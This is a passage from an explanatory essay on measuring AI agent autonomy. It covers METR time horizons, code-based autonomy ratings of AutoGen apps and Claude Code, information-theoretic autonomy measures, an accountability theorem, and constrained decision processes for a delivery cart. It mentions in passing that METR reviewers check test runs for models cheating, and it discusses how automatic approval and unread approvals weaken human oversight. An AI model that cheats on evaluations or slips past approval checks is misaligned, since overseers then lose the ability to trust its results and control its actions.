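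The June study excludes non-interactive use, in which nobody sends prompts as the agent works. Anthropic describes such use as a substantial share of activity, and it is probably where agents act most independently.

### Testing what an agent can do alone

Records of use cannot reveal what an agent would have managed if people had left it alone. The best-known test of that comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. At METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed measuring an AI model by its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

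1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long. For some tasks it has only an expert's estimate.
2. The model attempts each task six times, with tools but without human help. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
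3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time.
4. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic, and it can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the horizon and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates *h* and *b* from the results. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers, gives the horizon of the model Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 50 minutes, or 290 minutes. If *b* were 1, the model would succeed on 67% of tasks half that long and 33% of tasks twice that long. It would reach 80% only on tasks of about 73 minutes. A company that cannot tolerate failure half the time therefore needs the horizon at a higher success rate, which can be several times shorter.

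METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, slightly more than tripling each year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months, or an eightfold increase each year. METR updated its tests in November 2026 and, according to Newsroom America, added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

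A horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes means that a model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person that long. It does not measure how long the model can work without help. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so at five times human speed, such a task would take about an hour. An agent can also run for a long time without the task being difficult. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. A long task in METR's sense is one that people can't easily split, such as debugging a system where each repair exposes another fault.

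The direction of the trend is more certain than any single horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). METR had few very long tasks at the time, and could often only guess how long people would need for them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the results to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere from about 2 to 11 hours.

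Equal multiples of a time horizon may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

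Longer tasks would narrow the uncertainty, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

The tasks also limit what a buyer can learn from a horizon. They are self-contained, mostly concern software, and usually have answers that a program can check. The human times come from people new to the task, who are slower than someone who knows the company's code. The November update added work that requires judgement, and the models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff scored new AI evaluations that models had designed and considered none of them useful.

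### Reading the code

Both methods so far require someone to run the agent, which may be costly or dangerous. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, propose reading its orchestration code instead. This is the software around the language model that passes it information, carries out the actions it chooses and determines when a person gets a say. They tried the idea on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for such agents. A rater places the application at one of three levels on five attributes, of which the first two concern the agent's possible impact and the others concern oversight:

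| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for particular actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | A container that shields the host machine | Both the internet and the host machine |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit on the number of steps | Flexible, without a limit |
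| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user on when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Most ratings depend on a few settings, such as AutoGen's `human_input_mode`, which a developer can set to "always", "terminate" or "never". Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight got the highest autonomy rating for actions because they could run arbitrary code, and seven got it for human involvement because all or most of their agents never consulted the user. All ten kept at least some logs.

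The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But kappa was only 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. Developers can add their own tools or a second framework, so the AutoGen settings don't always show what an agent can do. Low agreement on actions, the attribute that matters most for damage, is a serious weakness in a method meant for large-scale use.

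Settings can mislead in other ways. An AutoGen agent set to "always" asks for input after every step, so it gets the lowest autonomy rating. But if the developer has also given it an automatic reply, it may continue after a delay when nobody answers. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the automatic reply moves the agent from needing approval to allowing time for a veto. Cihon and colleagues raise a similar problem about frequency, since an agent that needs approval for every mouse click and one that needs it only after several searches both have a human in the loop.

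A rater who reads the code also cannot tell how the model will behave in unfamiliar conditions, how specific its goals will be, or whether users will read what they approve. Two of the five attributes, actions and environment, measure power more than independence. Cihon and colleagues reduce this problem by reporting the attributes separately instead of adding them up.

The method is most useful before launch, when there is no record of use. It can also uncover risky defaults. Most of the ten applications kept AutoGen's standard settings, but one, Composio, consistently overrode them so that its agents ran code outside the protective container.

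### One coding agent, three ratings

Two measures suggest opposite conclusions about how independently Claude Code worked when people used it with Claude Opus 4.5 around the start of 2026. METR's test gives the model a time horizon of nearly five hours, which suggests considerable independence, but the median turn in the record of use lasted only about 45 seconds.

A rater can apply Cihon and colleagues' criteria to Claude Code, though they did not rate it themselves. It gets the highest rating for actions because it can run code, and the highest for environment when it runs on a developer's own machine with internet access. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists loops, background sessions and subagents among its features. These give it the middle rating for orchestration if the user limits the number of steps, and the highest if not. Its rating for human involvement also depends on the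 user's settings, ranging from the lowest with the defaults to the highest with full automatic approval.

The ratings also respond to different events. The first two columns of results in the table follow from how the methods work, and the last column is a prediction.

| Change | Time horizon | Code rating for human involvement | Record of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user switches on full automatic approval | No change | From lowest to highest | Fewer pauses, perhaps more interruptions |
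| Claude Opus 4.6 replaces Claude Opus 4.5 | From about 5 to about 12 hours | No change | Longer turns if users set harder tasks, shorter ones if the model finishes the same tasks sooner |
| The user stops reading what she approves | No change | No change | Faster approvals, which only a log of response times would reveal |

The third change is the most worrying for safety and the hardest to detect. An auditor who looked only at the code would still find that the agent asks before every action.

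Anthropic sees the contrast between long horizons and short turns as a sign of "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable, since horizons measure how difficult a task is for people and turn lengths measure elapsed time. A turn may also be short because the request was small, such as a one-line change that would take even the most capable agent 45 seconds.

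Benchmark horizons may also overstate what agents can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The projections are not METR's measurements and the tasks differ, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program checks it. Some of the gap between benchmark and internal horizons may therefore be unused capability, and some may be due to users correctly judging that the agent would get their messier tasks wrong.

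To find out which explanation fits its own work, a company could give the agent fifty bugs that its developers have already repaired, in an isolated copy of the repository with approvals switched off. The original reviewers could then judge the repairs without being told which came from the agent.

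## Measuring self-determination with information theory

The measures so far depend on a list of goals, a set of test tasks, or a person whose interventions an evaluator can count. Bacteria and unsupervised programs have none of these. Researchers in artificial life and theoretical biology therefore compare how well a system's present state and its surroundings each predict its next state. This requires only a record of the system and its surroundings over time.

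### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a variable *X* takes the value *x* with probability *p(x)*, its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 because it always lands heads. A coin that lands heads three times in four has an entropy of about 0.81 bits. *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (Fernández, Maldonado and Gershenson, 2013) gives the same value for a string with three 0s for every 1.

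Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

The last term is the uncertainty about *X* that remains for someone who knows *Y*. Suppose one person flips a fair coin and another reports the result by phone. If the reports are always right, the mutual information between coin and report is 1 bit. If they are wrong one time in four, the listener remains 0.81 bits uncertain, so the mutual information is 0.19 bits. If the reporter guesses, it is 0. The conditional version, $I(X;Y \mid Z)$, is the information *Y* adds about *X* for someone who already knows *Z*.

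### Two measures of autonomy

In *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective* (2008), Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues proposed two measures of this kind. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, later used them to search for the boundaries of living individuals. With *S* for the system's current state, *E* for the environment's, and $S_{\text{next}}$ for the system's state one step later, the measures are

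$$A^* = I(S_{\text{next}}; S), \qquad A = I(S_{\text{next}}; S \mid E)$$

*A\** measures how much information the system's current state gives about its next state. *A* measures how much information the system's current state adds for an observer who already knows the state of the environment. In the 2008 version of *A*, the observer also knows the environment's history. Bertschinger and colleagues recommend *A* for a system that cannot influence its environment and *A\** for one that fully controls it. Most agents have some influence over their environment but don't fully control it.

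The two measures are different ways of dividing the same total, which is everything that system and environment together reveal about the next state:

$$I(S_{\text{next}}; S, E) = H(S_{\text{next}}) - H(S_{\text{next}} \mid S, E)$$

Subtracting and adding $H(S_{\text{next}} \mid S)$ splits the total into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(S_{\text{next}}) - H(S_{\text{next}} \mid S)}_{A^*} + \underbrace{H(S_{\text{next}} \mid S) - H(S_{\text{next}} \mid S, E)}_{I(S_{\text{next}};\,E \,\mid\, S)}$$

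Doing the same with $H(S_{\text{next}} \mid E)$ gives $I(S_{\text{next}};E) + A$. Since the total is the same,

$$A^* + I(S_{\text{next}};E \mid S) = A + I(S_{\text{next}};E)$$

This is the chain rule for mutual information. The term $I(S_{\text{next}};E \mid S)$ is the information the environment provides about the system's next state beyond what its current state already provides. When this term is 0, Krakauer and colleagues call the system informationally closed.

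### A cart with two lanes

Suppose the delivery cart drives on a path with two lanes, left (0) and right (1). Each minute it passes a sign that shows 0 or 1. An engineer watches many one-minute runs, each with a coin flip for the cart's lane and another for the sign. The cart could follow one of three rules:

- It keeps its lane and ignores the sign. The old lane predicts the new one perfectly, whether or not the engineer has seen the sign, so *A\** and *A* are both 1 bit.
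- It copies the sign, taking the left lane for 0 and the right lane for 1. The old lane is irrelevant, and both measures are 0.
- It treats 0 as "stay" and 1 as "change lanes". The new lane is then the exclusive-or of the old lane and the sign, meaning that it is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An engineer who knows only the old lane can do no better than guess, so *A\** is 0. For one who has seen the sign, the old lane settles the matter, so *A* is 1 bit.

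Under the exclusive-or rule, neither the old lane nor the sign predicts the outcome alone, but together they determine it. Researchers call such information synergistic. *A* counts the whole bit towards the cart, while the other side of the chain rule counts the same bit as an inflow from the sign. More data can't settle which is right, because neither the cart nor the sign has a separate share of the bit. Bertschinger and colleagues also define a causal version of their measure for cases where system and environment influence each other, but they acknowledge that synergy remains a problem for it.

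The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose the cart keeps its lane, and the sign now displays whichever lane the cart is in. *A\** is still 1 bit, but *A* falls to 0 even though the cart drives exactly as before, because an engineer who has read the sign learns nothing more from the old lane. This makes *A* unsuitable for systems that control their surroundings.

Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, divide the information more finely. Unique information comes only from the system, shared information is available from either the system or the environment, and synergistic information requires both. *A\** is the sum of unique and shared information, and *A* is the sum of unique and synergistic information.

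| The cart's rule | *A\** | *A* | Inflow, $I(S_{\text{next}};E \mid S)$ | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its lane | 1 | 1 | 0 | Unique to the cart |
| Copies the sign | 0 | 0 | 1 | Unique to the sign |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | Synergistic |
| Keeps its lane, and the sign displays it | 1 | 0 | 0 | Shared |

Ingel and colleagues suggest that the system's unique information may be the best measure of autonomy, though they leave the question open. The split is clear in these four cases, but in more complicated ones it depends on which formula is used, and researchers have not agreed on one.

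### Scores of trained and evolved agents

Ingel and colleagues calculated the measures for small agents that learned by trial and error. One agent had to reproduce a repeating pattern of symbols, which the experimenters sometimes hid from it. *A* tracked the agent's reliance on memory, as it should. It made up most of the total information when the experimenters hid the pattern in more than half of the rounds, which forced the agent to remember it, but only a small part when the pattern was usually visible.

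Another agent collected food in the corners of a five-by-five grid. Both measures fell as its behaviour approached the best possible. In the version where the best policy was always to go after the food, the agent's unique information fell to 0 because the food's position determined where the agent went. So an agent can lose autonomy on these measures by getting better at responding to its surroundings.

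*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compared 97 tiny neural networks that had evolved in simulation to follow a path marked with turn symbols. All 97 completed every path, but their wiring differed widely. In the easiest version of the task, each symbol had a fixed meaning, and *A* was close to 0. In the other two versions, the meanings changed between trials, so an agent could benefit from working them out and remembering them, and *A* was about 1 bit. *A* hardly varied among agents on the same version. It therefore reflected what the task demanded and gave very little information about how a particular agent worked.

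A causal version of *A* did vary between agents on the same task. To calculate it, an experimenter puts the agent into every possible state and records what follows. That is feasible for a network with four internal units, but not for a language model.

Albantakis also asks whether memory should count as autonomy. An agent that remembers what a symbol means got that information from its environment, so an observer who knows enough of the environment's history can predict what the agent remembers. If *A* accounts for a long enough history, it may measure only random noise inside the agent. For a coding agent, whose knowledge comes from its training data and the files it has read, *A* could measure little except the randomness in the model's output. Albantakis argues that memory frees a system from its immediate surroundings and should not be discounted altogether, which seems right.

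### Where the system ends

The measures require the rater to draw a boundary between system and environment, and moving that boundary can change the score. The cart that copies the sign has an *A\** of 0, but if the rater counts the sign as part of the cart, the enlarged system's state predicts the next lane and *A\** rises to 1 bit. A cart that someone steers by joystick also looks self-determined if the rater counts the operator as part of the system.

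Krakauer and colleagues prove that neither measure can fall when the system grows. Building on this, they enlarge a candidate system step by step, keeping an addition if autonomy rises and the inflow from outside shrinks. An unrelated clock would fail this test, because it raises *A\** without reducing the inflow. The joystick operator would pass and be counted as part of the system. That may suit a biologist who wants to know whether an ant or its colony is the individual, but a buyer wants to know how independent the cart is of its operator.

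A coding agent's boundary is even harder to draw. The file where it keeps notes could count as part of its memory or part of the repository. If the rater counts the file as part of the environment, *A* drops for every decision that the notes predict.

Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018), in *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit*, doubt that correlations can reveal the boundary between a system and its environment, since either one could have produced them. They replace some of the connections in a model with random noise and measure how much the system's later behaviour changes. Their models consist of infinitely many simple units, which makes the calculation tractable, but the models are still far from describing a robot.

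### How much data the measures need

Mutual information estimated from a small sample can be positive even when the true value is zero. If someone flips two unrelated coins twice each, the chance that each coin shows one head and one tail is one in four. In that case, the estimated mutual information is one bit.

The number of observations needed grows quickly with the number of states. Ingel and colleagues sorted the pattern-copying agent's memory contents into 15 bins and used 600 time steps for each estimate. With six possible states of the environment, there were 15 × 15 × 6 = 1,350 combinations of old state, new state and environment, more than twice the number of observations. Many of these combinations may never occur, but estimation would be infeasible for a larger agent. A coding agent described by 20 yes-or-no facts, in an environment described by another 20, would have 2⁶⁰ combinations,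 about a billion billion.

Starting conditions can also affect the result. *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (2025) reports simulations of rows of ten cells that change according to fixed rules. Under some rules, the mutual information between a cell's successive states depended heavily on the row's starting pattern. The interval between observations matters too. A cart's lane hardly changes within a tenth of a second, so *A\** will be high at that interval, but knowing today's lane may not help predict tomorrow's.

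### High scores without a goal

A clock whose hour hand steps through twelve positions scores log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, on both measures. The cart that keeps its lane scores only 1 bit because it has fewer states. Size had a similar influence in Albantakis's experiment, where *A\** correlated at 0.99 with the entropy of the agent's states. Dividing by the entropy removes the effect of size, but it gives the clock the maximum score.

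Persistence also raises the score, whether or not the agent has a reason for it. A cart with jammed steering keeps its lane as reliably as one that has good reason to stay there, so the two score the same. A cart that picks a lane at random every morning and stays in it all day also gets that score, because it keeps its choice. If it picked at random every minute, it would score 0, since its old lane wouldn't help predict its next one.

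*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) offers a partial remedy by counting only the information a system needs about its environment to keep existing. According to *Hybrid Life* (2022), a review of research on artificial and biological agents, the method identifies this information by scrambling the relation between the system and its environment. The clock would score zero because it runs equally well whatever happens in the room. But survival is a poor substitute for a machine's actual goal, since the delivery cart would get credit for finding its charger but not for delivering a parcel.

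### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, use mutual information for a different purpose. They argue that once AI agents are autonomous enough, nobody can divide responsibility for certain outcomes in an acceptable way. Their profile of an agent has four parts, each between 0 and 1:

- Epistemic autonomy is the independence of the agent's beliefs from its supervisor's, $1 - I(B_a;B_h)/H(B_a)$, where $B_a$ stands for the agent's beliefs and $B_h$ for the supervisor's. If the agent's beliefs have an entropy of 1 bit and share 0.19 bits with the supervisor's, the result is 0.81.
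- Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent does something outside the supervisor's approved set. With ten possible actions, an action is in that set if the supervisor would choose it more than 5% of the time.
- Evaluative autonomy is how far the agent's valuation of outcomes differs from the supervisor's, as a fraction of the greatest possible difference.
- Social autonomy is the number of messages the agent sends on its own initiative, divided by one more than its total number of messages. Six such messages and three that a human requested give 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6.

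Only epistemic autonomy is a measure of mutual information, and it too rewards randomness. An agent whose beliefs are pure noise scores 1.

The theorem concerns groups in which humans and AI agents influence one another in a loop, as when a developer comments on an agent's repairs and the agent adapts to her comments. Tibebu and Shemtaga set four conditions for dividing responsibility for an outcome:

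1. Only those whose actions affected the outcome get a share.
2. Nobody's share exceeds the probability of the outcome, given that person's or agent's own action and knowledge.
3. At least one share is above some minimum.
4. The shares add up to 1.

They multiply executive by epistemic autonomy for each AI agent in a loop and call the lowest product $\hat\Lambda$. The other two parts of the profile play no role in the theorem. They then argue that, for outcomes that arise from the loop as a whole, nobody's foresight can exceed $1 - \hat\Lambda$. By the second condition, nobody's share can exceed it either. If the smallest loop has *n* members, their shares add up to at most $n(1 - \hat\Lambda)$, which is less than 1 whenever

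$$\hat\Lambda > 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

This threshold is the accountability horizon. For one developer and one coding agent, it is 0.5. If the agent's executive autonomy is 0.8 and its epistemic autonomy is 0.7, their product is 0.56. The shares of responsibility then add up to at most 2 × 0.44 = 0.88, so at least 12% of the responsibility falls to nobody.

The proof assumes that each AI agent's policy is a blend of a human-aligned part and an autonomous part, that feedback around the loop settles into a single equilibrium, and that whoever affects an outcome can foresee it to some extent. Tibebu and Shemtaga show how to relax the first assumption. The limit on foresight is a bigger problem. If an outcome occurs 95% of the time, anyone who knows this can predict it with 95% confidence, however little they know about the agent, but the theorem would cap that confidence at 44% in the example. An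 inequality in the paper's appendix includes the outcome's base rate, but the final bound leaves it out.

The second condition can leave responsibility unallocated even when no AI is involved. Suppose a driver takes a blind corner too fast, with a 5% chance of a crash, and crashes. He could bear at most 5% of the responsibility, and there is nobody to bear the other 95%. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid such cases below the horizon only by assuming that the foresight of everyone involved adds up to at least 1. Without that assumption, responsibility can go unallocated at any level of autonomy, so the horizon is not the sharp boundary they describe.

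They also acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if the first condition requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, and that it never applies to systems without a loop. Their experiments on 3,000 randomly generated groups check that the formulas are consistent with one another, not that they describe real organisations.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also conclude that transparency and audits cannot solve the problem at a fixed level of autonomy. For transparency, this is largely true by definition, because an agent's epistemic autonomy falls when its supervisor learns more about its beliefs. If better logs reduced the coding agent's epistemic autonomy from 0.7 to 0.6, the product would fall to 0.48, below the horizon, even though the agent could still do everything it did before.

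## Modelling how constraints limit what an agent can do

An information-theoretic score requires a record of past behaviour. A site manager about to impose a new rule on the delivery cart has no record of how the cart behaves under that rule. She needs to know beforehand how much choice the rule will leave the cart and how much it will slow deliveries. An engineer can calculate both if she writes the rule in mathematical form.

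### Possible, permitted and obligatory actions

Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues model actions as nested sets. The outermost set contains every action that anyone or anything in the situation might take. The next contains the actions the agent can take, the third those it is permitted to take, and the innermost those it is required to take.

Suppose the cart reaches a junction where the list has five entries: climb the stairs, cross the road, take the courtyard, take the perimeter path, and wait. The cart can't climb the stairs as a porter could, because it has wheels. It could cross the road, but the rules forbid it. That leaves three actions to choose from. If a fire alarm rings and the rules then require the cart to wait, waiting is the only action left.

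On this view, adjusting an agent's autonomy means moving one of the boundaries. An engineer who fits the cart with legs enlarges the set of possible actions, which makes the cart more self-sufficient. A manager who lets it use the pedestrian crossing enlarges the set of permitted actions, which makes it more self-directed. The sets don't always nest, because a manager can oblige the cart to do something it can't do, such as enter a building whose door is locked.

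Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, treat an agent's decision as an optimisation problem in which limits on what it may do are constraints. They warn that these limits may lead to worse decisions because they leave fewer solutions. That happens only if a limit rules out something the agent would otherwise have done. Banning the cart from ten detours it would never have taken removes ten options without changing its behaviour, so the number of remaining actions is a poor measure of how much a rule restricts an agent.

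Nested sets also do not account for chance. The cart selects a route, and whether it disturbs a pedestrian depends on who is walking there, so disturbing a pedestrian is not one of the options it selects from.

### Decision processes with caps

A Markov decision process models repeated choice under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state, and a reward for each step. For the cart, a state could include its position, its battery charge and the people nearby. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

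The agent's objective is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward:

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. The reward is fixed in the model, even if its designer described the task badly.

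A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with a cap. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set it out as follows. Each cost $C_k$ has an expected total $J_{C_k}(\pi)$, calculated in the same way as the reward, and a limit $d_k$. The feasible set contains the policies that respect every limit, and the agent should use the best of them:

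$$\Pi_C = \{\pi : J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \text{ for every } k\}, \qquad \pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_C} J_R(\pi)$$

The feasible set corresponds to the permitted actions in Bradshaw's account, but it contains whole policies. A constraint is binding if removing it would change what the agent does.

### Three routes for the delivery cart

Suppose the cart can take three routes between two buildings. Route A takes 4 minutes and has a 10% chance of disturbing a pedestrian. Route B takes 6 minutes with a 2% chance, and route C takes 10 minutes with no chance. The objective is to minimise the average time. Each delivery is a single choice, so discounting has no effect.

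Without a cap, the cart always takes A. A cap of 15% on the average chance of a disturbance makes no difference, because A already meets it. With a cap of 5%, the cart can no longer take A every time. It could always take B, but that would use only 2 of the 5 percentage points. It does better by taking A with some probability *p* and B otherwise:

$$0.10\,p + 0.02\,(1-p) = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.375$$

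The average time is 0.375 × 4 + 0.625 × 6 = 5.25 minutes. Mixing A with C would also meet the cap, but would take 7 minutes on average.

The Lagrange multiplier of a constraint is the rate at which the best achievable result improves as someone loosens the cap. If the manager raises the cap from 5% to 6%, *p* rises to 0.5 and the average time falls to 5 minutes. Loosening the cap by 0.01 therefore saves 0.25 minutes, so the multiplier is 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 25 minutes per unit of probability. A cap that isn't binding has a multiplier of zero.

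| Cap on disturbances | Best policy | Average time | Saving from one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Always A | 4 min | None |
| 8% | A with probability 0.75, otherwise B | 4.5 min | 15 seconds |
| 5% | A with probability 0.375, otherwise B | 5.25 min | 15 seconds |
| 1% | B or C with equal probability | 8 min | 2 minutes |
| 0% | Always C | 10 min | 2 minutes |

The last column is the most useful to a manager who has to set the cap. Between 10% and 2%, lowering the cap by one percentage point adds 15 seconds per delivery. Below 2%, it adds eight times as much. The 15% cap doesn't change the cart's route now, but it may still be worth keeping. If a new canteen doubled the number of people on route A and the risk there rose to 20%, the cap would make the cart start using B.

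The coin toss is a general feature of these problems. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy without randomness, but a constrained one may not, as Roy and colleagues point out. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) states that with a single constraint, some mixture of two deterministic policies is optimal. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), a text on algorithms for such problems, the optimal policy needs randomness in no more states than there are constraints. A cart with two caps and thousands of states would therefore need to toss a coin in at most two states.

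### Finding the multiplier by trial

In a real system, nobody has a table of three routes with known risks. Engineers instead let the multiplier adjust itself during training. They combine the objective and the constraints in one function, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k \left(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\right)$$

The agent looks for the policy that maximises $\mathcal{L}$. Meanwhile, a second rule raises each multiplier $\lambda_k$ while the agent exceeds the corresponding cap and lowers it, but never below zero, while the agent stays under that cap.

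Suppose the multiplier for the cart with a 5% cap starts at 0 and changes after each round of deliveries by 100 times the excess over the cap. The cart begins with route A, which is 0.05 over, so the multiplier rises by 5 each round until it reaches 25, where B becomes as attractive as A. If the cart breaks the tie in favour of B, it is 0.03 under the cap and the multiplier drops by 3. After that, the multiplier moves between 22 and 29, and the cart uses A in three rounds out of every eight, which is the optimal share of 0.375.

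The cart uses only one route in any round, though, so the right mixture exists only as an average over the rounds. An engineer who stops training at the wrong moment gets a cart that always takes A. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), who argue for constraints in machine learning in *Position*, had to damp the changes in the multiplier before the method found the right answer to their own test problem.

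### Caps and penalties

Many engineers skip the cap and subtract a fixed penalty from the reward. For the cart, that means minimising

$$\text{minutes} + w \times \text{probability of a disturbance}$$

with a weight *w* that someone picks beforehand. Route A scores 4 + 0.10*w*, route B scores 6 + 0.02*w*, and route C scores 10. A and B are equal at *w* = 25, and B and C at *w* = 200. Below 25 the cart always takes A, between 25 and 200 it always takes B, and above 200 it always takes C.

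No penalty weight makes the cart use its full 5% allowance. At exactly 25, the optimal mixture ties with every other mixture of A and B, including "always A", so the penalty gives no reason to prefer it. A small change in the weight near 25 also has a large effect. Lowering it from 26 to 24 raises the risk of a disturbance from 2% to 10%.

The owners might refuse to let a coin flip determine how much risk pedestrians face. The cart would then have to take the same route every time, and a 5% cap would select B, as would any penalty between 25 and 200. But a cap and a penalty can still select different routes. Suppose a fourth route, D, takes 5.8 minutes with a 4% risk. Under the cap, D is the best single route because it is faster than B and safe enough. No penalty selects D, because A scores better at any penalty below 30 and B scores better at any penalty above 10.

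Ramirez and colleagues prove the same point with a small problem in which cos *x* must be as small as possible, for *x* between 0 and 90 degrees, while sin *x* stays at or below some limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30 degrees. Replacing the limit with a penalty on sin *x* gives 90 degrees if the penalty's weight is below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0 degrees if it is above 1, which stays further below the limit than necessary at the expense of the objective. Fixed penalties can work when the problem is convex (roughly, the trade-off curve has no dents) and someone knows the right weight, but training a neural network seldom meets either condition.

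Even where a suitable weight exists, finding it can be expensive. Roy and colleagues trained a simulated agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement:

- With the marker requirement alone, all 7 runs met it and many of them performed well.
- With the marker and lava requirements, 2 of 49 runs met both and performed well.
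- With all three, none of 343 runs did.

Seven values per weight make a coarse grid, and a better search would probably have found weights that worked. But each extra requirement multiplied the number of runs by seven, and each run required full training.

Ramirez and colleagues' strongest objection to penalties concerns accountability. An inspector can check whether an agent stays within a cap, and anyone who relaxes the cap from 5% to 8% has to change the specification. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement just as effectively, but it looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for real preferences, such as a smoother ride, where more of one thing can reasonably make up for less of another. They also acknowledge that an agent that meets a constraint on training data may violate it on new data.

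Their criticism doesn't cover penalties that apply only to the excess over a limit. Suppose the penalty is zero for an average risk up to 5%, and *w* minutes per unit of probability beyond that. Exceeding the cap saves the cart 25 minutes per unit, so any weight above 25 keeps its average risk at exactly 5%, with the optimal mixture. The engineer therefore only needs to choose a large enough weight.

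### Averages and single cases

A 5% cap on the average chance of disturbing someone does not limit the number of people disturbed or the risk on each route. Over 1,000 deliveries the cart will disturb about 50 people, and in nearly half of such batches it will disturb more than 50. Someone walking along route A when the cart comes through faces a 10% chance of being disturbed, whatever the average is. Route A accounts for three quarters of all disturbances, since it contributes 0.375 × 10% = 3.75 of the 5 percentage points.

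A manager who writes "no more than 5%" could mean an average over all deliveries or a limit for each one, and she might really want no disturbances at all. The difference matters:

| Rule | Best policy | Average time | Risk on a single delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% on average | A with probability 0.375, otherwise B | 5.25 min | 10% or 2% |
| At most 5% on every delivery | Always B | 6 min | 2% |
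| No disturbance, ever | Always C | 10 min | None |

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes limits on expected totals as "soft" constraints and contrasts them with constraints on trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions. A trajectory constraint could limit the cart to one close pass per trip, so a morning trip with no close passes would not allow two on an afternoon trip.

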